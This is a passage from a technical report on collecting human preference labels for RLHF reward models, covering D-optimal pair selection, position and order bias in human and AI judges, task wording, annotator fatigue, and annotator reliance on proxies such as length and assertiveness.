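A team may have thousands of candidate pairs but only enough money to label some of them. *Optimal design* is the branch of statistics that provides methods for choosing the most informative subset. Under its most common criterion, *D-optimality*, the team chooses the subset that maximises the determinant of the information matrix.

Each comparison contributes p(1 − p) times the products of its feature differences, as in the variance formula given earlier. For 1,000 pairs that differ in both accuracy and length, with weak preferences, the total is

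M = 250 × [[1, ρ], [ρ, 1]], so det M = 62,500 × (1 − ρ²).

The determinant of M is 62,500 for a balanced sample, 22,500 for the first sample at ρ = 0.8, and zero at ρ = 1. The values of w_a and w_l that are compatible with the labels form an ellipse whose area is proportional to 1/√(det M), so the ellipse is 1.67 times as large at ρ = 0.8 as in the balanced case. At ρ = 1 it becomes an infinitely long strip, along which weight can shift between accuracy and length without changing any prediction.

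The determinant also ranks candidates for the next label. The table shows how much one more pair would add to the first sample.

| Next pair | Increase in determinant, weak preferences | Increase if annotators choose the accurate answer 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate answer is longer | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| Accurate answer is shorter | 1.00% | 1.00% |
| Differ only in accuracy | 0.28% | 0.28% |
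| Differ only in length | 0.28% | 0.77% |

A pair in which the accurate answer is shorter is as useful as nine ordinary pairs. When annotators strongly prefer accuracy, pairs that differ only in length are almost as useful, because it is still uncertain which answer annotators will choose.

Recent selection methods differ mainly in how they treat that uncertainty. *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation* (Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues, 2024) maximises the logarithm of the determinant but leaves out p(1 − p), since nobody knows the preferences in advance. The method can therefore fix the whole plan before collecting any labels. The paper also proves that the same plan minimises the worst-case uncertainty of the predictions. *Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Scheid, Boursier and colleagues, 2024) likewise chooses all pairs beforehand, which suits large collections where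 labels arrive in bulk. The paper contrasts this with the usual practice of generating several answers to a prompt and picking two at random.

In *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Liu, Shi and Sun (2024) keep the factor p(1 − p), re-estimate the weights as labels come in, and choose the annotator along with the pair. Each annotator has a number β that multiplies the difference in reward and measures how consistently that person picks the better answer. The information in a label is proportional to β²p(1 − p). If two answers differ by one point, this quantity is 0.20 for an annotator with β = 1, 0.42 for β = 2 and 0.28 for β = 4. The annotator with β = 4 is less informative than the one with β = 2 because their choice is nearly certain. But choosing annotators this way undoes random assignment, so differences between annotators can again be confounded with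 differences between prompts.

*Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2025) applies D-optimal selection to batches of recorded behaviour from an agent that is still learning, so that people can judge many comparisons at once.

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, object that the determinant is the wrong target, because a reward model mostly needs to identify the better answer and D-optimality uses labels on pairs for which that is already clear. They choose pairs whose predicted winner is still in doubt. In the first sample, if the annotators are right nine times in ten and ignore length, the estimated advantage of a short accurate answer over a long inaccurate one is 2.2, with a 95% interval from about 1.5 to 2.9. D-optimality would select more such pairs even though the winner is clear. Zhao and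 Jun would select pairs of equally accurate answers of different lengths, for which the interval runs from about −0.3 to 0.3.

Their theory assumes that every pair has a true winner, even if the margin is narrow. If length has no value, pairs that differ only in length are exact ties, and a rule that keeps collecting judgments until there is a winner could use up the budget on them. A long run of ties is a useful result for a team testing whether a proxy matters, but the team needs to limit the number of judgments in advance.

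The savings in labels can be large. On 2,000 questions from the public dataset Nectar, the method of Mukherjee and colleagues needed 150 queries to rank answers as well as the next-best method did with 500. On HH-RLHF, it needed 300 instead of 1,000. The researchers simulated the feedback in both tests by fitting a reward to the existing labels and generating choices from it, using the same features that the method used to select questions.

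### Features that the selection method cannot see

In that simulation, only features in the method's representation could affect a choice. Real preferences may also depend on other features, and an optimal design protects only against proxies that the representation includes.

For example, if the representation contains accuracy and length but not their interaction, a plan with 500 pairs of each of the two kinds that differ in both features has a determinant of 62,500, while the plan that uses all six pairs has a determinant of about 27,800. A D-optimal plan would therefore leave out the pairs that could reveal the interaction. Once the representation includes the interaction, the first plan has a determinant of zero, and using all six pairs equally is optimal.

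The same problem arises when the features omit a proxy. If no feature measures confidence, for example, two answers that differ only in confidence have a feature difference of zero. The pair adds nothing to the determinant, so the method never selects it, even though such pairs would expose a reliance on tone.

Selecting pairs to remove one confound can create another. Suppose most of the short accurate answers in the pool are blocks of code written for coding questions. A method that seeks out short accurate answers to balance length will fill the sample with pairs containing these answers, and code formatting will then predict accuracy. The team would measure no correlation between length and accuracy, but a reward model that reads the whole text could learn to rely on the formatting.

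Most of these methods use a language model's embedding instead of a short list of named features. An embedding contains traces of many proxies, so it is less likely to omit one altogether. But Mukherjee and colleagues compressed theirs from 768 numbers per text to 10 or fewer, which can remove a proxy. The theory also requires the true reward to be a weighted sum of the embedding's features. Liu and colleagues warn that if the representation can't express people's real preferences, the estimated reward may be systematically wrong. More labels from the same design would not correct that error.

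A team can reduce the risk by adding every proxy on its list to the embedding as a separate, measured feature, and by balancing the selection within each type of prompt. It can also choose some of the pairs at random, say 200 of the 1,000. Unlisted features appear about as often in the random pairs as in the pool, so the team can compare these pairs with the rest to see whether the selection introduced a new correlation.

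### An early test in grid worlds

Most research on active selection measures how few labels a method needs. In *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024) tested more directly whether active selection can prevent proxy learning. They built six tasks, each with a proxy, in which an agent moves around a small grid. In three, the agent carries a glass of water to a goal square. The water is still when the agent stops, and in the training data the agent often stops at the goal, so a reward model can learn to reward still water. In the other three, the goal or the key that the agent has to fetch has a typical position or colour in 90% of training cases, but not in the test.

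The IMPEC method keeps a list of recorded attempts sorted from best to worst. It picks the attempt whose place in the list should most reduce uncertainty about the reward model's weights, then collects comparisons until it finds that place. This position gives further preferences without more comparisons, since an attempt is worse than everything above it and better than everything below. IMPEC and standard training on random pairs were both limited to 300 or 600 comparisons, depending on the task.

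The researchers then trained an agent on each learned reward and measured its true return. The table gives the mean and standard deviation over five runs with different random seeds. The p-value is for the hypothesis that IMPEC is better than standard training.

| Task | Proxy | Standard training | IMPEC | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | still water | 12.90 ± 8.20 | 18.13 ± 2.15 | 0.10 |
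| Dynamic Obstacles | still water | 7.17 ± 6.56 | 11.78 ± 2.82 | 0.09 |
| Lava | still water | 8.70 ± 12.83 | 17.65 ± 1.97 | 0.08 |
| Lava-Position | position of the goal | 3.51 ± 1.26 | 7.21 ± 2.20 | 0.01 |
| Fetch | colour of the key | 10.60 ± 2.85 | 11.52 ± 1.17 | 0.26 |
| Go to Door | position of the door | 1.58 ± 0.31 | 1.67 ± 0.53 | 0.37 |

On Lava, IMPEC doubled the return, mainly because fewer runs learned the wrong goal altogether. On Go to Door, it made almost no difference, and every method did badly. The statistical evidence is weak. Only Lava-Position has a p-value below the usual threshold of 0.05, and correcting for six tasks would lower the threshold to about 0.008, which is close to that p-value.

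Choosing informative pairs was not enough by itself. A method that selected individual pairs by expected information, without keeping a sorted list, scored 13.33 on Lava but only 7.33 on Empty, well below standard training. In a separate comparison with 25 runs per method, this kind of selection and standard training each failed in 6 runs, while IMPEC failed in 2 (p = 0.08 for the difference).

More data also helped standard training, which became as consistent as IMPEC when Chen and colleagues gave it 1,500 comparisons. They describe this as ten times IMPEC's data, but IMPEC used 150 questions for sorting in addition to its 150 sampled pairs, so standard training took five times the human effort.

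The grid tasks avoid a major difficulty of judging text, because the reward model received the positions and colours of objects directly as inputs. Both the true goal and the proxy were therefore in its representation from the start. A reward model for language must infer from the text whether an answer is accurate, and so must a method that selects its training pairs.

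## Controlling order, wording and working conditions

Even with well-chosen pairs and randomly assigned prompts, a label can depend on how and when the annotator saw the pair. Three kinds of order need separate controls: which response appears first in a pair, which pairs the annotator judged earlier, and which question the annotator answered first.

### Which response comes first

Suppose annotators favor whichever answer they read first, and pick it 62% of the time when two answers are equally good. In the Bradley-Terry formula, this bias adds 0.5 points to the first answer's score. Suppose also that the annotators ignore length and, without the bias, would pick the accurate answer nine times in ten.

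Suppose the team's software always shows the longer answer first. Annotators will choose the accurate answer 94% of the time when it is longer and 85% when it is shorter. A standard reward model scores each answer separately, so it has no information about position. It fits these labels by giving 0.5 points for length, even if the accurate answer is the longer one in exactly half of the pairs. Similarly, if one language model's answers always appear first, the reward model can learn to favour that model's style.

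The remedy is counterbalancing, which means showing half of the pairs in the order AB and half in the order BA. The team makes this split within each prompt type and each kind of pair, and as far as possible for each annotator. Annotators then choose the accurate answer 89% of the time whether it is longer or shorter, so length gets no weight. The estimated weight for accuracy drops slightly, from 2.2 to 2.1, because annotators' lean toward one position now acts as noise. An analyst who has recorded the positions can add a term for them and recover the 2.2.

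Human annotators seem to have a modest order bias, though its direction varies. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), a dataset of human comparisons, annotators favoured the second response by 5.1%. They may have remembered it better, but stronger models may also have written more of the second responses. Randomising the order would have ruled out the latter explanation.

*Quantifying the Impact of Cognitive Biases in Question-Answering Systems* (2019) gives better causal evidence, from a change on the Stack Exchange websites. In August 2009, the sites began listing answers with equal scores in random order instead of by age. An older answer was up to 30% more likely to be chosen when it was listed first than when the order was random. The preference for the first answer grew with the number of answers on the page, so it may be weaker when only two answers are compared. An earlier analysis that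 apparently pooled all the data found no significant effect.

A team can measure its annotators' position bias by showing them some pairs twice, the second time in reverse order. *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators* (2023) did this with sets of 15 pairs. Changed answers alone don't establish a bias, because an annotator choosing at random would also pick the same position both times in about half of the pairs. The team should check whether annotators pick the first position both times more often than they pick the second position both times.

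### Randomizing the order or judging both orders

Random order balances the bias across the dataset, but each label still contains it. Judging a pair in both orders makes it possible to remove the bias from that one comparison. Kirin (2026), in *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*, shows how to do this for an AI evaluator that gives a score s, which is positive when it favours the answer shown first. Let c be the answer that people preferred and r the one they rejected. Then

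content part = ½[s(c, r) − s(r, c)], and order part = ½[s(c, r) + s(r, c)].

Suppose a positive score favours the first answer, and an evaluator gives 2.0 when the preferred answer comes first and 0.4 when it comes second. The evaluator picks the first answer both times, so we can't tell from its choices alone which answer it favours on content. Half the difference between the scores is the content part, 0.8, which correctly favours the preferred answer. Half their sum is the order part, 1.2.

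In these invented scores, the order part is 1.5 times as large as the content part, which is the average ratio Kirin found. The evaluator was a small network that predicted human choices in HH-RLHF from a language model's internal states. An earlier version of the paper reported an accuracy of about 95%, but in that test the preferred answer always came first. In the new analysis, accuracy was 94.9% on the same test and 19.2% when every pair was reversed. In 75.8% of pairs, the evaluator favoured whichever answer came first. The content part alone was right in 64.7% of pairs.

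A random order would have given 57.1%, the average of the two fixed orders. The bias does not inflate this figure, but the figure understates what the evaluator had learned, because the effect of order still overrode the effect of content in many individual pairs. Randomizing the order during training had not prevented the bias, which was largest after the second pass through the training data and had vanished by the fourth. These results come from one small evaluator, but the check is easy to apply to any judge that reads two answers together.

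A second human judgement costs as much as the first. In the example with the 62% lean, if two people independently judge each pair in opposite orders, they agree on about 80% of pairs, and 99% of those labels are correct. Judging 1,000 pairs this way takes 2,000 judgements. Keeping only the agreed labels would remove many close comparisons, which may be the ones that best separate accuracy from a proxy. To estimate the weights, the team will usually learn more by spending the extra money on new pairs in random order. Judging both orders is more useful when individual labels matter, for example in a test set.

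### Position bias in AI judges

Many teams use language models to label some or all of their pairs. Position bias can be much larger in these judges than in people, and it differs from model to model. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), the first response won the majority of repeated judgements on 21 of 29 questions with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and on 17 of 29 with GPT-4.1-mini, though the second result is compatible with chance.

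*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) examined AI judges that saw every pair in both orders. The share of items on which the judge's choice changed when the order was reversed ranged from 8% to 84%, with a median of 40%. Some of these changes may be ordinary inconsistency, but in 18 of 27 runs the judge chose the model-written text at a significantly different rate when it came first than when it came second.

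Changing the labels on the options doesn't stop an AI judge from favoring the first one. *When the Judge Acts* (2026) had an AI judge choose among images. Random choice would have selected the first image 27.8% of the time. The judge selected it in 44.8% of calls when asked only for its choice, and in 51.8% when arbitrary two-character codes replaced the letters A to D.

Position can dominate a reward model's test results too, if the model reads both answers together. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested several such models with the answers in two fixed orders and in a mixed order. On an instruction-following benchmark, the accuracy of one model, RRM-7B, was 75.8% in one order, 29.6% in the other, and 51.0%, close to guessing, when the orders were mixed. This was an extreme case.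 Across six benchmarks, reversing the order changed RRM-7B's accuracy by an average of 22 points, compared with averages of 1 to 6 points for the other four models. The most stable model had trained with shuffled answers, but it also differed from the rest in other ways.

Correcting the bias doesn't always bring an AI judge closer to human judgement. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) studied judges that rate a single text by choosing from a list of described scores, so the order they examined was that of the scores rather than of two responses. They arranged a five-point scale in ten orders, with each score appearing twice in each position, and compared the average of the ten ratings with ten ratings in one fixed order.

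Balanced orders significantly improved the correlation with human ratings in 8 of 12 judge-dataset combinations, mainly for strongly biased judges. Some judges favoured the first option and others the last. Ten random orders did about as well as the balanced set. For the judges that benefited, three orders gave roughly two thirds of the gain. Telling a judge to ignore the order had almost no effect.

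Even small biases affected which answer was rated highest. Switching from a fixed order to balanced orders changed the highest-rated answer on 15 to 41% of prompts. When a judge rated several criteria at once, the order of the criteria also shifted ratings by up to 0.8 points on the five-point scale. An AI judge may therefore give different ratings depending on whether it rates accuracy or clarity first.

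### Which pairs came before

Annotators also adjust their standards to what they have already seen. *Relevance Assessments for Web Search Evaluation* (Sakai, Tao and Zeng, 2022) reviews several experiments in which people rated documents for relevance. In a 1988 study, people who saw the most relevant documents first tended to underrate them, perhaps because they were saving the highest ratings for later. A 2004 study found an order effect in lists of intermediate length, but not in lists of 5 or 75 documents. The researchers suspected that rating 75 documents had exhausted the participants.

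Sakai and colleagues ran a much larger comparison, collecting eight labels for each of 32,375 pairings of a search topic with a document. Four labels came from assessors who saw the documents in random order, and four from assessors who first saw the documents that many search systems had ranked highly. The two methods took about the same time per document and produced similar agreement between assessors. But the prioritised order tended to make assessors favour the highly ranked documents, and the two sets of labels could produce quite different rankings of the search systems. A team that sorts its response pairs by expected quality, or by the model that wrote them, runs a similar risk.

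A change in how strict an annotator is overall cancels out when they compare two answers, but the weight they give a single feature can still drift. For instance, after reading several padded answers about medicine, an annotator may lose patience with length and prefer a short answer to the next coding question.

To balance such effects, let A, B, C and D stand for the team's four types of prompt. The simple rotation ABCD, BCDA, CDAB, DABC puts each type in each position once, but B comes directly after A three times and never directly after C or D. A better plan is:

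| Order | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | D | C |
| 2 | B | C | A | D |
| 3 | C | D | B | A |
| 4 | D | A | C | B |

Each type still appears once in each position, and it now also comes directly after every other type once. In the assignment plan described earlier, each annotator judges 48 pairs, 12 of each type. That makes 12 rounds of four, so each annotator can complete each of the four orders three times. The team shuffles the rounds and randomly assigns the letters to prompt types, which answers Fisher's objection to fixed patterns. The plan balances only which type comes immediately before each pair within a round. Shuffling protects on average against effects that last longer or carry over between rounds.

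### How the task asks the question

Small changes in wording can also change answers. *Annotation Sensitivity* (Kern, Eckman and colleagues, 2023) cites a classic example from survey research, in which people respond differently depending on whether they are asked if the government should "forbid" or "allow" cigarette advertisements on television. Questions about opinions are more sensitive to wording than questions about facts, so "Which answer is better?" should be more sensitive to its wording and context than "Which answer is accurate?"

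The order of questions can have a similar effect. Kern and colleagues report an experiment by Beck and colleagues (2022) in which annotators judged whether tweets contained hate speech and whether they contained offensive language. The annotators found hate speech in 46.6% of tweets when that question came first and in 39.3% when it came second. Order made much less difference for offensive language, which they found in 33.8% of tweets when that question came first and in 35.4% when it came second.

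In their own experiment, Kern and colleagues tested whether such differences carry over to models trained on the labels. They recruited 917 annotators in the United States and randomly assigned each to one of five versions of the task. All versions used the same 3,000 tweets and the same definitions, and three people labelled each tweet in each version. They then trained separate language models on each version's labels for 2,250 of the tweets, and tested them on the other 750 with labels from all five versions. The last two columns of the table show balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on tweets with the label and its accuracy on tweets without it.

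| Version of the task | Labelled offensive (%) | Labelled hateful (%) | Model accuracy, offensive (%) | Model accuracy, hateful (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 51.6 | 26.8 | 77.2 | 69.0 |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8 | 29.6 | 79.2 | 70.4 |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5 | 28.2 | 80.2 | 68.1 |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all for offensive language | 54.4 | 33.5 | 79.7 | 70.1 |
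| All tweets for offensive language, then all for hate speech | 59.0 | 31.8 | 79.4 | 69.6 |

The share of tweets labelled offensive varied by 7.4 percentage points across versions and the share labelled hateful by 6.7, while model accuracy varied by 3.0 and 2.3 points. Models trained on the one-screen labels were the least accurate at recognising offensive language. For hate speech, models needed the most labels to reach an acceptable accuracy when the labels came from the last version in the table. Training and testing on the same version gave no advantage.

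The random assignment is good evidence that the task design changed the labels, but the experiment doesn't show why. On the single screen, the button for hate speech always came first, and some annotators may have stopped after ticking one box. Seeing both categories together may also have led annotators to distinguish them more sharply. Kern and colleagues note that they should have included a version with the buttons reversed. The direction of the effect also isn't stable, since putting both questions on one screen went with fewer "offensive" labels in this experiment but more in Beck's.

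Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026) later repeated the exercise with AI annotators. In *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, seven language models labelled the same 3,000 tweets under 12 task designs. Repeated runs of one design agreed closely, with a median kappa of 0.91, but agreement between designs was only 0.76. Among designs that did not ask for a confidence score, the share of tweets labelled offensive varied more for the AI models (a standard deviation of 4.6 points) than for people (3.3 points). For hate speech, the figures were 5.1 and 2.7.

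People and AI models could also react to the same change in opposite ways. Asking both questions together lowered the share labelled offensive by 6.0 points among people and raised it by 2.7 among the models. A pilot with only human annotators or only AI judges therefore can't show how the other group will react to a change in the task. Reiter and colleagues did not train any models on their labels, so it is still unmeasured how the AI annotators' variation affects a trained model.

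Both experiments used yes-or-no labels of sensitive content, and the effects could differ in size for comparisons between answers. But the format of the question also matters for preferences. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, annotators who compared two responses with equal helpfulness ratings showed a consistent preference for one of them in 45.5% of cases. If a team collects ratings for some kinds of pairs and direct choices for others, the format becomes a confound.

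Kern and colleagues found no version of the task clearly superior and recommend using several. In the running example, three of the six annotators in each group could first say which answer is more accurate and then which is better overall, while the other three answer in the opposite order. If the weight for length differs between the halves, the team knows that the design of the task affects it. If each annotator sees only one version throughout, the definitions in one can't influence answers in the other. Changing how people judge, through training or new instructions, requires a separate experiment.

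### Fatigue, pay and changes between batches

Working conditions can create a proxy if they change along with the mix of pairs. Suppose the team has 500 pairs in which the accurate answer is longer and 500 in which it is shorter. The second kind needs more rewriting, so annotators receive it last. By then they are tired and choose the accurate answer 80% of the time instead of 90%. Fitting a weight for each feature gives 1.8 for accuracy and 0.4 for length, although nobody preferred longer answers. If the team had mixed the two kinds throughout, fatigue would have lowered the weight for accuracy to about 1.7 and left the weight for length at zero.

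The same thing can happen when the team revises its instructions, hires new annotators or adds answers from a new model halfway through. To remedy this, the team can treat each delivery of pairs as a block and give every block the same mix of prompts and kinds of pairs. It can also have some of the later annotators label earlier pairs to check whether the labels have changed.

The evidence that fatigue harms labels is mostly indirect. Kern and colleagues suspect that it does, because annotators in two versions of their task had to go through all their tweets twice, but they did not test this. Random order lets the team test for fatigue without collecting extra judgements. The first and second halves of its annotators' workloads contain 576 judgements each, which is enough for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 90% to about 84%. Response times would help explain such a fall,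 since a tired annotator and one who is rushing may make similar errors.

Pay and deadlines could affect which features annotators use. Someone who earns a fixed sum per judgement has a reason to work fast, and it takes less time to notice length or formatting than to check a fact. The team could test this by paying by the hour and requiring a minimum reading time in a random half of the rounds. If length carries less weight in those rounds, haste is part of the reason annotators rely on it. Comparing annotators with different pay would need many more people, because individuals differ in many other ways.

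### The rater-state proposal

Stress might shift annotators' preferences in a particular direction rather than just adding errors. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that sustained strain leads annotators to favour answers that offer immediate and unconditional emotional validation. They call a lasting change in an annotator's condition a *rater state shift*, and a *rater state confound* when it affects the recorded labels. In this report's terms, the confound is a form of annotator bias, but one that can change over time in the same person.

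Their argument starts from a simple mixture. Let p₀ be the usual probability of preferring one answer, f the share of judgements that annotators make under strain, and δ the change in probability that strain causes. The average probability in the data is then

p = p₀ + f·δ.

With p₀ = 0.5, f = 0.2 and δ = 0.15, strain raises the probability to 0.53. More labels from the same source don't remove the extra 0.03. A reward model that fits the 0.53 exactly will score the validating answer about 0.12 points higher than it otherwise would. Training a policy on that reward multiplies the odds of the validating answer by exp(0.12/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. If λ is 0.1, the odds more than triple.

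Shared working conditions also reduce how much information a large workforce provides. If 1,000 annotators work in groups of 200, each gives one judgement, and judgements within a group have a correlation of 0.1, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that the 1,000 judgements provide only as much information as about 48 independent ones. The correlation makes the average shift harder to estimate, although it does not cause it. Agreement between annotators is also no longer a sign that their judgements are free of the shift.

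The derivation follows from its assumptions, but these numbers are all illustrative. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present no data from annotators and acknowledge that direct evidence from preference ranking is limited. They rely mainly on reports about content moderation, where workers have described disturbing material, high volumes, low pay and little support. Those reports make strain plausible in similar jobs, but they don't establish that strain changes which of two answers people prefer.

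The proposal is more useful as a plan for an audit. The most direct of its five predictions is that annotators prefer validating answers more strongly as their exposure to distressing content grows. Testing this requires records from individual annotators, which companies rarely publish. The planned pilot study would instead analyse how three successive versions of one open model answer 200 prompts. It would check whether the proposed measures of emotional style are reliable and whether they vary with the type of prompt. Even a positive result could not link that style to any annotator's condition.

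A team that collects its own data can test whether distressing material changes people's preferences if it records who judged each pair, when, and how many of that person's preceding prompts involved subjects such as abuse or self-harm. In ordinary data, people who see more of these prompts may also work on different tasks or under different instructions. If the team has randomized the sequence, the amount of distressing material just before a given pair is random, so a change in preferences after such material would be evidence of a causal effect. Stable preferences would count against a short-term effect but could not rule out strain that builds up over months.

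## When annotators themselves judge by the proxy

Careful ordering and steady working conditions can stop the task from creating a proxy, but annotators may already judge by one. Suppose the team repeats the plan with six pairings, with accuracy and confidence as the features. When only accuracy differs, annotators pick the accurate answer 80% of the time. When only confidence differs, they pick the confident answer 70% of the time. A reward model that fits these labels gives about 1.4 points for accuracy and 0.85 for confidence, which are the weights the annotators used. A policy can then gain about 0.85 points by making a hesitant answer sound confident, even if the answer is wrong.

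Because the team balanced the pairs, the choice of pairs can't explain the preference for confidence, so it must come from the annotators. The remedy depends on why they have it. Some may simply like a confident tone. Others may want accuracy but be unable to check it, so they take confidence as a sign of it. That often works in conversation, because people tend to hesitate when they are unsure, but in the team's balanced pairs confidence is unrelated to accuracy.

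### The assertiveness experiment

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, showed that an assertive tone can mislead people even when the question is purely factual. They collected 1,500 outputs from five language models that summarised news, described products and answered how-to questions. Some prompts included a preamble, hidden from annotators, telling the model to sound either cautious and uncertain or authoritative and persuasive. Other preambles asked for simple or complex language. Crowdworkers then marked factual errors and other faults. Because the preambles might also have changed how many errors the answers contained, the researchers marked 300 examples themselves to serve as expert labels.

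| Preamble | Factual errors, crowdworkers (%) | Factual errors, experts (%) | Crowd rate as a share of expert rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1 | 12.5 | 57 |
| None | 4.3 | 20.3 | 21 |
| Assertive | 2.2 | 24.6 | 9 |

Crowdworkers reported three times as many errors in the cautious answers as in the assertive ones, but experts found twice as many in the assertive answers as in the cautious ones. A reward model trained on the crowdworkers' marks would learn to prefer assertive answers, even though they contained more errors.

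The expert rates come from only 50 to 60 answers per preamble, too few to establish that the cautious answers were more accurate. The evidence is stronger that crowdworkers missed more errors in assertive answers (22 percentage points) than in cautious ones (5 points). The experts were also the researchers, who knew the hypothesis. The preambles changed more than tone. Cautious answers tended to be shorter and so made fewer claims that could be wrong, and refusals rose from 3.5% to 24%, although the researchers excluded refusals from these figures. Rewriting each answer in two tones while keeping the facts the same would isolate assertiveness better.

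Language complexity barely changed the crowdworkers' error rate, so the bias does not extend to every feature that might suggest expertise. In the rewritten pairs of Bharadwaj and colleagues (2025), described earlier, people usually rejected the version with added jargon. Both results show that a team can't assume its annotators share a plausible-sounding bias.

Overall quality ratings also rose with assertiveness (correlation 0.68), but it's unclear which causes which, since good answers may also sound more assertive. Llama 2, the one model in the comparison trained with RLHF, was more assertive than the others at the same quality rating. Hosking and colleagues treat this as only preliminary evidence that RLHF increases assertiveness, because the models also differed in other ways.

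### Narrower questions and checked answers

Asking about each feature separately doesn't help much if annotators answer every question from a general impression. The crowdworkers in the assertiveness experiment still judged by the proxy, even though they had a separate question about factual errors and had instructions to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google.

In another test, Hosking and colleagues found that one fault in an answer can lower annotators' ratings of its other qualities. They paired some answers with a distractor, which the same model had written for a different prompt. Annotators rated the distractor lower more than 97% of the time, so they were paying attention. They correctly marked it as less relevant, but they also marked it as less factual and more self-contradictory, although neither quality depends on the prompt.

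Separate questions can still direct annotators' attention. The overall ratings of people who had checked an answer for errors tracked those errors more closely than the ratings of people who had not. The team could therefore ask about accuracy before asking for a choice, provided it also tests the reverse order, since question order can change the answers.

For facts, a better remedy is to take the label from a check against sources. In the factorial plan for accuracy and length, an expert has already checked every version, so the team can use the result as the label in the 667 or so pairs that differ in accuracy. Annotators who favour length would have got many of these wrong. In the other 333 pairs, both answers are equally accurate, and the annotators' preference for length would still affect the labels unless the team recorded those pairs as ties. Expert checks also don't determine how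 much accuracy should count against clarity or tact. The team has to decide that, even if it chooses a rule that the more accurate answer always wins.

Hiding a cue works when the team can remove it without changing the content. If annotators see both answers as plain text, bold type can't sway them. The team could measure how much formatting affects judgments by showing the formatted version to a random half of the annotators. Hiding tone or length is harder, because the team has to rewrite the answer, and the rewrite may lose information.

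The team can also correct for a bias after measuring it. It could give the reward model a confidence score for each answer as a separate input during training, then hold that input constant when scoring new answers. Because the pairs are balanced, the input would account for most of the 0.85 points without also capturing the effect of accuracy. But if the score measures confidence poorly, the reward model can learn the remaining bias from the text of the answers.

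### Asking which features mattered

A choice between two answers doesn't record the reason for it, but the annotator may be able to supply one. In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024) ask people which features mattered and infer that the unmentioned features did not. The method then creates new training pairs by swapping the unmentioned features between the two options and keeping the label. If three unmentioned features differ, it can create seven new pairs from one judgement.

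In the running example, the method could remove both the confound and the bias. Suppose the annotators who favour length judge the 500 pairs in which the accurate answer is longer and the 500 in which it is shorter. They pick the accurate answer 475 times in the first group and 325 times in the second, but always say that they chose on accuracy. The method adds a copy of each pair with the lengths swapped and the label unchanged. Among the resulting 2,000 pairs, the accurate answer wins 80% of the time whether it is longer or shorter, so length gets no weight. The 200 mistaken choices remain, and each now has a mistaken copy. The same swap would also balance the original sample of 900 and 100 pairs.

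This works because the annotators give the intended feature as their reason, even though it does not fully explain their choices. If they said they wanted a thorough answer, the method would preserve the preference for length. Hosking and colleagues doubt that asking people to explain their scores can fully reveal their biases.

Peng and colleagues tested the method mainly on mushrooms described by six features, such as colour and smell. In simulations, it needed fewer comparisons than ordinary preference learning to find the right reward, especially when only one feature mattered. It also did better in a flight-booking task, where GPT-4 extracted the important features from descriptions people had written.

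The results of a study with 36 people again favoured asking for reasons. People who described the important features in their own words did not take significantly longer than those who only made comparisons, while people who had to compare every feature did. With 12 people per group, though, the study could easily have missed a moderate increase in effort.

The study also told participants the rule for what made a mushroom tasty, so it tested whether people can report a rule they know, not whether they can identify what influenced their own choices. Text is also harder to edit than a list of mushroom features, and Peng and colleagues note that swapping a quality such as toxicity between two texts may be difficult.

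### Training annotators and changing the question

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tested whether a team can change how people judge without changing what they value. Participants compared short paths of a delivery vehicle on a grid. They all learned the same scoring system, in which each move subtracted one point, a coin added one and reaching the goal added 50.

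Two people who accept this system can still disagree about which of two paths is better. One may add up the points along each path (its partial return), while the other may ask how far each path fell short of the best available decisions (its regret). A path that collects a coin while heading away from the goal does well on partial return but badly on regret. A learning algorithm has to assume that people follow one of these rules, and it misinterprets their labels if they follow the other.

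The researchers tried to get people to judge by a target rule by showing them each path's partial return or regret, training them to calculate it, or rewording the question. The control question was "Which path do you prefer?", and the alternatives included "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" for partial return and "Which path reflects better decision-making?" for regret. The last column of the table shows whether an algorithm that assumed the target rule learned a better reward from the resulting labels than from the control group's.

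| Intervention | Target rule | Participants (treated / control) | Choices closer to the rule | Better learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Display the figure | partial return | 39 / 42 | yes, p < 0.01 | yes |
| Display the figure | regret | 43 / 42 | yes, p < 0.01 | yes |
| Training | partial return | 10 / 10 | yes, p < 0.01 | no, worse |
| Training | regret | 10 / 10 | yes, p < 0.01 | yes |
| Training, then a new task | partial return | 10 / 10 | yes, p < 0.01 | yes |
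| Training, then a new task | regret | 10 / 10 | no difference | yes |
| New question | partial return | 9 / 9 | yes, p < 0.05 | yes |
| New question | regret | 9 / 9 | slightly, not significant | yes |

Displaying the figure is only a proof of concept because it requires knowing the true reward. Training had clear effects on the task people trained for. Regret training did not carry over to a new task, perhaps because calculating regret had tired people out, and they already followed that rule fairly closely without training. Rewording the question had a small effect. In another version with random teleports, a question intended to favour a third rule significantly moved people towards regret instead, so a new wording needs its own test.

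Random assignment makes this good evidence that training and wording can change judgements. But most groups were very small, the researchers judged the last column by eye from graphs, and the task was far simpler than comparing texts. A team collecting feedback could similarly explain what should count, let annotators practise on pairs with known answers, and tell them when length or tone has misled them.

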